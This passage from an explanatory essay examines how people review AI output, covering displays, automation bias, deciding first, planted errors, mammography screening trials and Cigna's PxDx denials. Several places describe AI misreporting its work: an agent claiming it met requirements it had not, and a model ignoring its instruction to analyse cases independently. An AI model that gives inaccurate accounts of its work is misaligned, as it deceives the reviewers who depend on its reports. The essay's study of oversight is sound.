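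Accuracy rose from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new one, or from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The paper's averages imply that both extra judgements came from the correct answers, of which people accepted 22 out of 24 with the old display and all 24 with the new one. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. They did catch the same number faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271.

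The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong. On a seven-point scale, people who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 on average with the new display, up from 3.6. Those who correctly rejected a wrong answer with the same display averaged 4.2. A firm that rechecked its reviewers' least confident decisions would therefore have tended to recheck the errors they had caught and skip the ones they had missed.

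The green ticks are a likely cause. The researchers filled in the display by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. The tick looked like the result of a check but only repeated the claim the reviewer was supposed to check. In the lease example, an agent could tick "read all 40 contracts" even though the conversion software had dropped the annexes from six of them. A reviewer who signs because every requirement has a tick can give a reason for signing, but her only evidence is the agent's word.

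The study had no version without ticks, so it can't show that the ticks were the cause. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic (which nine of the twelve mentioned), and missed errors elsewhere. Doing some real checking may have added to their confidence.

The samples are small, so the results are only suggestive. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from about half a standard deviation worse to almost one standard deviation better, and the interval for finding errors faster also includes zero. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. A working product would also need software to write the requirements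 and annotations, and that software would add its own mistakes.

### Evidence or a verdict

A larger experiment gives more reason to be wary of displays that give the reviewer a conclusion. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. They made about 30% of the answers wrong. Participants saw either the whole article, the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, or a short explanation by a language model.

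| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers that people accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last row is an estimate calculated from the two rows above it, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but overall accuracy doesn't show most of the harm, because someone who accepted every answer without reading would still score 70%. The explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. They also increased people's trust in the AI that had extracted the answers, even though people trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the paragraphs or the articles.

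Irons and colleagues connect this to older research on automation, which found that people usually benefit when a machine gathers information for them but become worse at catching its errors when it also recommends a decision. The paragraphs only gathered information, while the explanations recommended a decision. The explanations were also biased, because the researchers had prompted the model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check it. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that set out the case for and against an answer, which might do less harm.

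The paragraphs worked well for simple facts, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries that drew on several parts of an article, people were most accurate with the whole article, although its advantage over the paragraphs could have been due to chance. The participants had no stake in the result beyond their pay, so professional reviewers may be more careful.

A link to the source leaves the decision to the reader, but it is useful only if the reader opens it. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot. Even with ChatGPT, whose references got the most attention, they clicked only about 12% of them. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from systems whose references were less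 accurate. If someone else later relies on such an answer, the link is weak evidence that anyone has checked it.

Highlighting saves the reader a click and some searching. In an experiment in *HoT* (2025), people judged whether a language model's answers to arithmetic and reading problems were right, and they took nearly 25% less time when the model highlighted the facts in the question that its answer relied on. But wrong answers can come with equally convincing highlights. *HoT* compares this problem to misleading citations, which cause people to trust answers they should reject.

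### Tools for lawyers, scientists and programmers

There is less evidence about professionals checking work in their own field. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes an encouraging 2021 experiment by Norkute and colleagues, in which legal experts spent less time editing AI summaries when the software highlighted the source text. The highlights also increased the experts' trust in the summaries, which is an improvement only if the summaries were trustworthy.

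Farzi and colleagues argue that highlighting a possible flaw still leaves the lawyer to find the correction. They built a prototype for checking AI summaries of depositions, which are transcripts of sworn testimony taken before a trial and average about 3,760 lines in their dataset. A language model splits the transcript into short facts, each with its page and line numbers. The software then shows which facts the summary covers fully, partly or not at all, and whether the summary's citations support its claims. In one example, a summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy. The cited passage supports the amount but does not show that it was for life insurance, so the software marks the citation as insufficient.

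The prototype lists missing facts, whereas the auditor's model gave her only the 12 clauses it had found. But a model also writes this list, and if it overlooks a fact in the transcript, the software can't report that fact as missing from the summary. Farzi and colleagues have not tested the prototype with lawyers or measured how long a review takes with it. A lawyer might spend less time searching the transcript and more time deciding which missing facts matter.

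In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) watched specialists at work, beginning with five graduate students who used a basic chat window and tables of evidence. The researchers made the system produce errors. The students usually read the answer first and then looked for evidence that matched it, and some stopped after checking a few entries. So the researchers built a system that lets people inspect the evidence in stages. It draws on a database of facts from more than 155,000 scientific papers and first shows a summary of the facts it has retrieved. The reviewer can then reveal the answer, expand groups of related facts and open the original sentence behind any fact that looks doubtful.

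Six food-science researchers tried the system. One thought it odd that the system had found so few foods connected with heart disease, and discovered that it had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. After the researcher corrected the search, the results made much more sense. The same researcher doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric, and opened the source. It described an experiment in which scientists had injected curcumin into blueberries.

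The stages made it possible to trace both mistakes, but the researcher had to know enough to suspect something was wrong. Not everyone found the system easy to use, and two of the six sometimes overlooked the box they had to tick to see the answer. Lee and colleagues did not measure time or accuracy, and they leave open whether the design reduces the effort of checking or only redistributes it.

*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), an interview study about scholarly references, suggests that easier checks could let peer reviewers look at citations they now skip for lack of time or expertise. It also found that reviewers were reluctant to rely fully on an AI's judgement of whether a citation was sound. If they have to check that judgement as well, they may save little time, but the review could still cover more citations.

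Programmers are in a better position because a computer can run some of the checks for them. A compiler can reject certain mistakes. If an agent has changed who may access a system, Jarmak recommends tests that try different users and confirm that the software refuses those it should. Such tests give the reviewer evidence that does not depend on the agent's description. But passing tests are evidence only about the behaviour they exercise, and tests that an agent generates can repeat its mistaken assumptions. Jarmak warns that passing tests can speed up approval when the risk lies outside what they cover.

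Jarmak also argues that a large code change with weak tests is much harder to check than to accept, because the reviewer has to work out how it behaves across many files. This argument draws on existing research and practice rather than an experiment on different displays. Live formulas in a spreadsheet should help for the same reason as tests, since an accountant can change an input and see whether the total responds. They also have the same weakness, because a formula can add correctly but include the wrong rows. None of the experiments above tested live formulas.

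### What a display leaves out

Even an accurate account of what an agent did can omit a choice it made. The Seattle Aquarium has a different price for Washington residents, which visitors must tick a box to claim. The agent consistently assumed that the family lived outside Washington. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that they lived in the state. Only two participants in the opening Microsoft study noticed the assumption about the aquarium. The system prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

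Participants liked seeing assumptions listed, but a list can include only the ones its writer has recognised. Two people in the final study became suspicious when the list was short or empty. Some assumptions also have no correct setting. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and the three people who noticed wanted to use the average, highest and weekend prices respectively. The agent could ask its user about every such choice, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect this would be too burdensome.

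Displays also tend to leave out unsuccessful searches. A participant in the second Microsoft study preferred the specification because it showed what the agent seemed unable to find, while the other two displays conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". A reviewer who has to sign can correct the total if the agent found a youth price that contradicts it, but if the agent found no youth price, she has to look for one herself or tell the client that the figure is an estimate.

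The hardest omission to fix is the path the agent did not take. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a maze in which an AI has to pick the nearest of three exits. Drawing the route to the AI's choice proves that the route exists, but the reader still has to measure the other two. They predict that showing the shortest route to all three exits would solve the problem. An agent's analysis might do the equivalent by listing the sources it rejected and the searches that led nowhere, or by giving a range of answers under different assumptions. All of this gives the reviewer more to read, so someone has to decide what to leave out. Jarmak requires that the reviewer still be able to reach the omitted material and inspect the rule that excluded it.

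Some gaps would remain even then. Lee and colleagues point out that if a fact is missing from the retrieved evidence and the reviewer doesn't know it, nothing on the screen will prompt her to look for it. In the final Microsoft study, every participant thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check whether particular facts were right, but had to trust that the search was complete.

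## Experiments on when and how the reviewer gives a judgement

A reviewer who sees an AI's answer before looking at the evidence herself may shift her judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An obvious remedy, which requires no change to the display, is to have her record her own view before the software shows her the AI's.

### Recording a view first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied when 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars saw an AI's findings. Each radiologist looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's, and could then revise their own.

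When the AI flagged a finding, the group that saw the AI's output immediately reported the same finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that decided before seeing it. For findings that needed urgent care, the rates were nearly equal (67% and 65%). Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, which surprised the researchers.

But the radiologists who decided first made little use of the AI. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, and kept their original view in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. They called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. When they saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people would rather avoid the effort of reopening a finished diagnosis.

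Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had earlier tested a wider set of "cognitive forcing" methods, which make people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants, recruited online, had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it. A simulated AI was right three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click to see them. These methods cut the share who followed the AI to the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. All three worked about equally well, so deciding first had no clear advantage over waiting.

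The table shows the share of correct judgements in both experiments. The X-ray figures cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, and the estimates for meals are calculated from the published averages.

| Task and procedure | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, AI shown at once | 96% | 62% |
| X-rays, own view first | 94% | 66% |
| Meals, AI shown at once | 72% (estimate) | 8% |
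| Meals, forced to think first | 67% (estimate) | 27% |
| Meals, no AI | 40% (estimate) | 49% |

In both experiments, thinking first helped when the AI was wrong and hurt a little when it was right. On the X-ray figures, deciding first produces more correct judgements only if the AI errs more than a third of the time. On the meal figures, the threshold is about a fifth. These thresholds are rough, since the X-ray differences are small and uncertain. Overruling the AI when it is right also leaves an error in the finished work. The case for making reviewers think first is therefore weaker when the AI is very accurate, unless the errors this prevents are more serious than the ones it causes.

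### Doctors using a language model

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of whether it matters if the reviewer or the AI gives an opinion first. In the trial, 70 American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the model's opinion.

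On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the physicians who answered first. When those physicians then consulted the model, this part of their score rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The trial did not separately score cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. The model alone scored 87%, so following it was usually a good policy, and the trial provides little evidence about how either order works with a weaker AI.

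It also uncovered a fault in the procedure. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but apparently did not. In a sample of these cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matched cases where the model had not seen a physician's answers. A physician could easily have mistaken this repetition for confirmation. A simple fix would be to generate the AI's analysis separately and keep it hidden until the reviewer has recorded her own.

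People who record their own view first can still be swayed by an AI's. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions*, which analyses how far the experts moved, reports that their final answers fell about halfway between their first estimate and the AI's, whether or not moving improved them. The AI helped overall, but wrong advice overturned an initially correct answer in 7% of assessments. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it made the experts rely more on bad advice. People may adjust a percentage more readily than a yes-or-no finding.

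*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a version of this procedure for accountants. For material judgements, the software would hide the model's answer until the professional had recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or entrench a wrong first impression. The findings on veterinary radiologists are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

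### Deliberately wrong advice

Some researchers deliberately give experts wrong advice to see how many follow it. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

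| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The table somewhat overstates the harm of wrong advice, because it compares wrong advice with right advice, and part of the gap comes from right advice helping the radiologists.

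*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that compares wrong advice with no advice. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the falsely marked scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group gave just 30 readings of these scans, too few to show that wrong advice does not affect very experienced readers.

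Training in AI appears to protect people less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. All of them diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

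Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The flawed-advice group's average includes three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not stop flawed advice from lowering scores.

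These physicians also did not have to look at the advice. A reviewer whose job begins with the AI's draft must read it, and might be more exposed to its errors.

### When errors become rare

The mammogram experiment gave wrong advice in 30% of the later cases, and the ChatGPT trial did so in half. A good AI is wrong much less often, so the low-prevalence effect applies again. In the experiment described earlier, which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

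Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers of AI drafts behave the same way. In 1,000 drafts, an AI that errs half the time makes 500 errors, of which reviewers miss 35. An AI that errs 1% of the time makes 10, of which they miss 3. The better AI still leaves far fewer errors in the finished work, but reviewers are more than four times as likely to miss each one it makes. A fifty-fold drop in the AI's errors therefore produces only about a twelve-fold drop in missed errors.

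The wrong-advice trials may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors. A physician who has just caught two absurd recommendations has good reason to read the next one closely, unlike someone who has approved 200 sound drafts in a row.

One way to make errors less rare among the cases a reviewer sees is to remove those that are probably fine. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist who studies radiology, describes the trade-off in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026). With a cautious threshold for clearing scans without a radiologist, the AI wrongly clears fewer scans, but radiologists have to read more. As with any system that escalates only doubtful cases, someone also has to review a sample of the cleared cases.

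### Planted errors and stated error rates

A firm can also plant errors in a few drafts, send them through ordinary review and see which reviewers notice. If the AI errs in 1% of drafts and the firm plants errors in another 5%, reviewers will see errors about six times as often.

Planting errors also lets a firm measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, which it otherwise can't see because an error that nobody catches usually leaves no record. If a reviewer finds 51 of 60 planted errors, her detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 92%. If 1% of drafts contained a real error, she would need to review about 6,000 drafts to encounter 60 of them, and the firm still wouldn't know how many she had missed.

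The usefulness of these figures depends on which errors a firm plants. A wrong total is easy to plant and find, while an omission like the missing warehouse in the lease example is hard to plant and find. A firm that plants only wrong totals will learn only how well its reviewers check arithmetic. It must also remove every planted error before a client sees the file.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes a design for testing AI evaluators that could also help in testing human reviewers. Each test has a verified case and a copy in which one fact is wrong. The verified case matters because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In a small chemistry demonstration, ChatGPT caught three of five planted errors when asked for a routine evaluation. It caught the other two when told that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, but it also raised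 speculative concerns about the verified case. In one case it recognised that a unit was wrong but kept a conclusion that depended on that unit. A test of human reviewers should likewise score finding an error separately from correcting it.

The trials with wrong advice show that planted errors can expose over-reliance, but they did not test whether planting errors every week keeps people alert.

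A simpler idea is to tell reviewers how often the AI is wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested a version of this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Again, physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases, and three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the 72 physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

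The trial tested both parts together, so it can't show whether the general accuracy figure helped. I would guess that the traffic light had most of the effect, because it showed physicians which recommendations to doubt. The average rating of three other language models set its color. If all three miss the same error, the light will be green on a wrong answer, and the physician may trust that answer more than she would with no light. A stated error rate carries a similar risk if it is too low, as Lijo's test with an AI reviewer showed.

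### Reasons, responsibility and a second reviewer

Asking for written reasons is an old technique. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces forcing methods to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. It lists giving reasons for accepting or rejecting advice among the methods that have reduced over-reliance, but warns that people often find the most effective methods frustrating.

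Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists for a reason when they disagree with a high-confidence AI result about a critical finding. That would produce a useful record, but it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, so a tired reviewer could accept the AI's answer to avoid writing an explanation. Asking for reasons on a random sample of approvals as well would reduce that temptation.

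Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested how responsibility affects physicians' use of AI advice. In the study, 96 licensed physicians, split into four equal groups, diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise their answers. The control group got 59% of the final diagnoses right. Physicians told they were fully responsible got 60%, and those who shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 50%, although that drop could be due to chance. The fourth group, who saw a reminder of responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, got 72%.

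The shared-responsibility group and the group with timely reminders both revised their answers more than the others, but only the group with reminders did better. So the reminders seem to have helped people choose what to revise. The experiment needs repeating, since each group had 24 people and all of them knew which rules they were under. Full responsibility on its own made no measurable difference, which is a more sobering result for anyone who hopes that a signature makes reviewers careful.

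A prompt that appears only when the physician disagrees with the AI also does not help catch errors that both make. In this trial, physicians who agreed with the AI went straight to the next case.

A second reviewer can provide a check on the first if the second reading is independent. Two people who each miss 20% of errors independently will both miss 4%. If the same persuasive draft misleads both, they could both miss close to 20%.

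*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined what happens when the first of two readers is an AI. Second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong AI reading as after a wrong human one. People may find it easier to overrule software than a colleague. But final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which the same paper cites, replacing one of two radiologists with an AI did not reduce cancer detection, but it sent 38% more cases to arbitration, which takes time.

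### How much of the time saving survives

The main objection to recording a view first is that it brings back the work the AI was supposed to save. Bernstein's mock-jury research suggests that reading scans twice reduces a radiologist's legal liability, but Bernstein accepts that it takes longer.

Two trials used the same written cases, so the time saved by using AI can be roughly compared with the time added by answering before seeing its opinion. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with and without GPT-4. The median time per case was 519 seconds with the model and 565 without, a saving of 46 seconds. The trial's own estimate of the difference was 82 seconds, but the data were also consistent with no saving. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's opinion added 57 seconds on average,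 or 92 after excluding six physicians who had not followed the procedure.

With the larger time saving from AI and the smaller delay from deciding first, 25 of the 82 seconds saved remain, or about 30%. Any other pairing leaves no saving. The two trials used different versions of the tool, and both time differences could be due to chance, so this is only a rough guide. The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they decided first, which would preserve the whole saving, but that experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether AI saved any time.

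The objection about time is largely right for short diagnostic cases. There was little time to lose, though, because the AI had saved at most about 15%, and a physician has to read the case whichever opinion comes first. Physicians who answered first still improved their diagnoses after consulting the AI, from 75% to 82%.

The calculation looks better for long documents. In the earlier example of a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand, using the AI and checking its work takes about 23 minutes when it errs in 10% of drafts, which saves 67 minutes. If the reviewer first spends 15 minutes forming her own view, she still saves 52 of those minutes, or 78%, but she saves none if she first writes the whole brief herself.

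The auditor with 40 contracts could therefore spend five minutes on last year's file and write down the leases she expects before she opens the AI's list. If she writes "warehouse" and the list leaves it out, she has a reason to look for it. Her note would also show what she thought before the AI could influence her, which a click on "approve" can't do. The note would not help her find a lease that neither she nor the AI had thought of.

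## Records from working systems: time saved, errors missed and skills lost

Experiments on review usually last a few hours, and researchers often plant the errors. Breast screening provides evidence from everyday work. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, so a clinic can give AI part of the job and still have a person look at every image. A Swedish trial and a German study, which together included more than half a million women, tested this in different ways.

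### One reader or two

The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, Transpara software scored each woman's images for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists saw the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading.

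*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, in two groups of almost the same size. False alarms, where a woman came back for more tests and did not have cancer, were nearly equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, but the time saved was probably less than 44%, because most of the readings removed were second looks at low-risk images, which are probably quicker than average.

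Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the AI's score. They hoped that a low score would discourage false alarms and a high one would make radiologists look harder, making some use of the low-prevalence effect. The risk is that when the AI gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist sees the image, and she expects to find nothing.

The radiologists used their own judgment when reviewing the software's results. They were told to recall every woman in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

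### An alert after the radiologist decides

In the German study, PRAIM, two radiologists still read each woman's mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the company Vara that tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal before anyone read them. The software gave no initial warning about the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, it raised an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

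Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations. They changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. The veterinary radiologists described earlier also decided first, but they rarely changed their view when the AI's result differed from theirs. PRAIM's alerts may have worked better because they were rare and appeared only when the software's confidence was very high.

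| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 | 1,679 | 1,202 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 (adjusted) | 5.7 (adjusted) |
| False alarms per 1,000 women | 14.6 | 14.5 | 30.7 (adjusted) | 32.6 (adjusted) |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | two per woman | two per woman |

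PRAIM's results depend on a statistical adjustment because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. The adjustment changed the AI group's recall rate from higher than the control group's (44.5 per 1,000 women against 38.4) to slightly lower (37.4 against 38.3). Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment in several ways and it held up, but MASAI provides better evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers because it used random assignment. PRAIM is more useful for showing how radiologists respond to an alert.

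In PRAIM, catching the AI's rare mistakes also took a lot of reading. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each examination, so reading them all once would take about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if such examinations were left unread, the programme would need 57% fewer readings and would still find more cancers than it did without AI. The programme as a whole has to decide whether to accept that trade, because a radiologist reading any one image can't know whether it is among the 20.

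### Counting the cancers that got past review

Screening programmes can count many of the cancers they miss because a missed cancer is usually diagnosed later. An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear screening result and before the next round. Sweden records diagnoses in a cancer registry, so researchers can find these cases even when a woman never returns to the screening clinic.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (about 82 cases) in the MASAI trial's AI group and 1.76 (about 93 cases) in the control group. Chance could explain the difference, but the trial's main aim was to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and it did. Radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, counting all cancers found at screening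 or in the following two years.

Those percentages may overstate the AI's benefit. It helped radiologists find 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. So most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused harm. The trial has not yet shown how many of them were dangerous cancers worth finding early and how many were harmless ones whose detection leads to unnecessary treatment.

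An interval cancer is also not always a reviewer's mistake, since some grow quickly after the screening and others are invisible on the image. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 31%. In a review of 46 cases, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classed 17% as clear misses and 41% as showing nothing, with the rest in between.

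An AI-assisted process can miss a fair number of cancers and still be an improvement on ordinary human work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even with two readers.

Most offices have no comparable evidence. If the auditor misses the warehouse lease, no registry will record the error two years later, and the company may never discover it. No second group of auditors does the same work without AI. A firm could create some of this evidence by having someone redo a random sample of finished files, but it would have to pay for the work.

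MASAI and PRAIM also don't show that a professional can safely stop doing the analysis and only check it. In both studies, at least one radiologist still read every image before seeing the AI's marks. In MASAI, the AI mostly replaced the second reader. The equivalent for the leases would be an auditor who still reads all 40 contracts, while software replaces the colleague who used to reread them. The radiologist who signs has seen the evidence and can call the patient back for more tests, so she has a good basis for answering for the result.

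### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

A reviewer's signature can mean little, as a system at the US health insurer Cigna shows. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 on the system, which is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. When the codes don't match, the claim goes to a doctor employed by Cigna as a medical director, who signs the denial. PxDx is much simpler than a language model, and Cigna says it involves no AI, but the doctor has the same job as someone reviewing AI output.

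Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending one minute on each would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors would "click and submit", and that 50 denials took ten seconds.

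The system saved money partly because it made denials cheap to process. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills without looking at them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million.

Cigna replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It added that patients have already been treated by the time a claim is denied, and that providers in its network should not bill them for it. Cigna (2023) repeated this defence in a press release that July and described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says that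 a physician reviews each unmatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

Cigna's reply is partly a fair defence of the software, since matching codes is a reasonable way to approve routine bills. But software makes those approvals, so the 94% figure isn't evidence of how doctors handle the remaining claims. Doctors could also keep to the limit of 50 claims per batch and still sign off a whole batch in ten seconds. The reply would have been much stronger if Cigna had published how often its doctors opened a patient's file and how often they decided to pay a claim that the software had flagged.

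Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The company argued that its doctors make the decisions, as its health plans promise, because they are the ones who use the PxDx algorithm. In March 2025 the judge rejected this reading of the plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The judge added that, as alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

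This was an early ruling, so the judge had to assume that the patients' account was true. Nobody has yet proved in court how the doctors worked. The judge also dismissed the patients' direct claims for unpaid benefits, and removed three of the six patients from the remaining claims because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not handled their bills. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

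A fourth patient left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remained. Later that month, both sides proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether those two can represent a larger class of patients (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

### What speed and approval rates can show

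The Cigna figures are damning because a doctor can't open, read and weigh a file in 1.2 seconds. Review times are usually harder to interpret. In PRAIM, radiologists spent 16 seconds or less on half of their readings of examinations tagged as normal, and they still found cancers among those examinations. An experienced reader with the right image in front of her can do a real check very quickly. A reviewer can also leave a document open for 20 minutes while she answers email, so a long review time doesn't prove that she checked it.

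Approval rates are just as ambiguous. Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 50 of 1,000 drafts. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 50 has the same 95% approval rate as one who rejects 50 at random and catches only two or three of the mistakes. If a firm responds to a high approval rate by asking for more rejections, it may just get more random ones.

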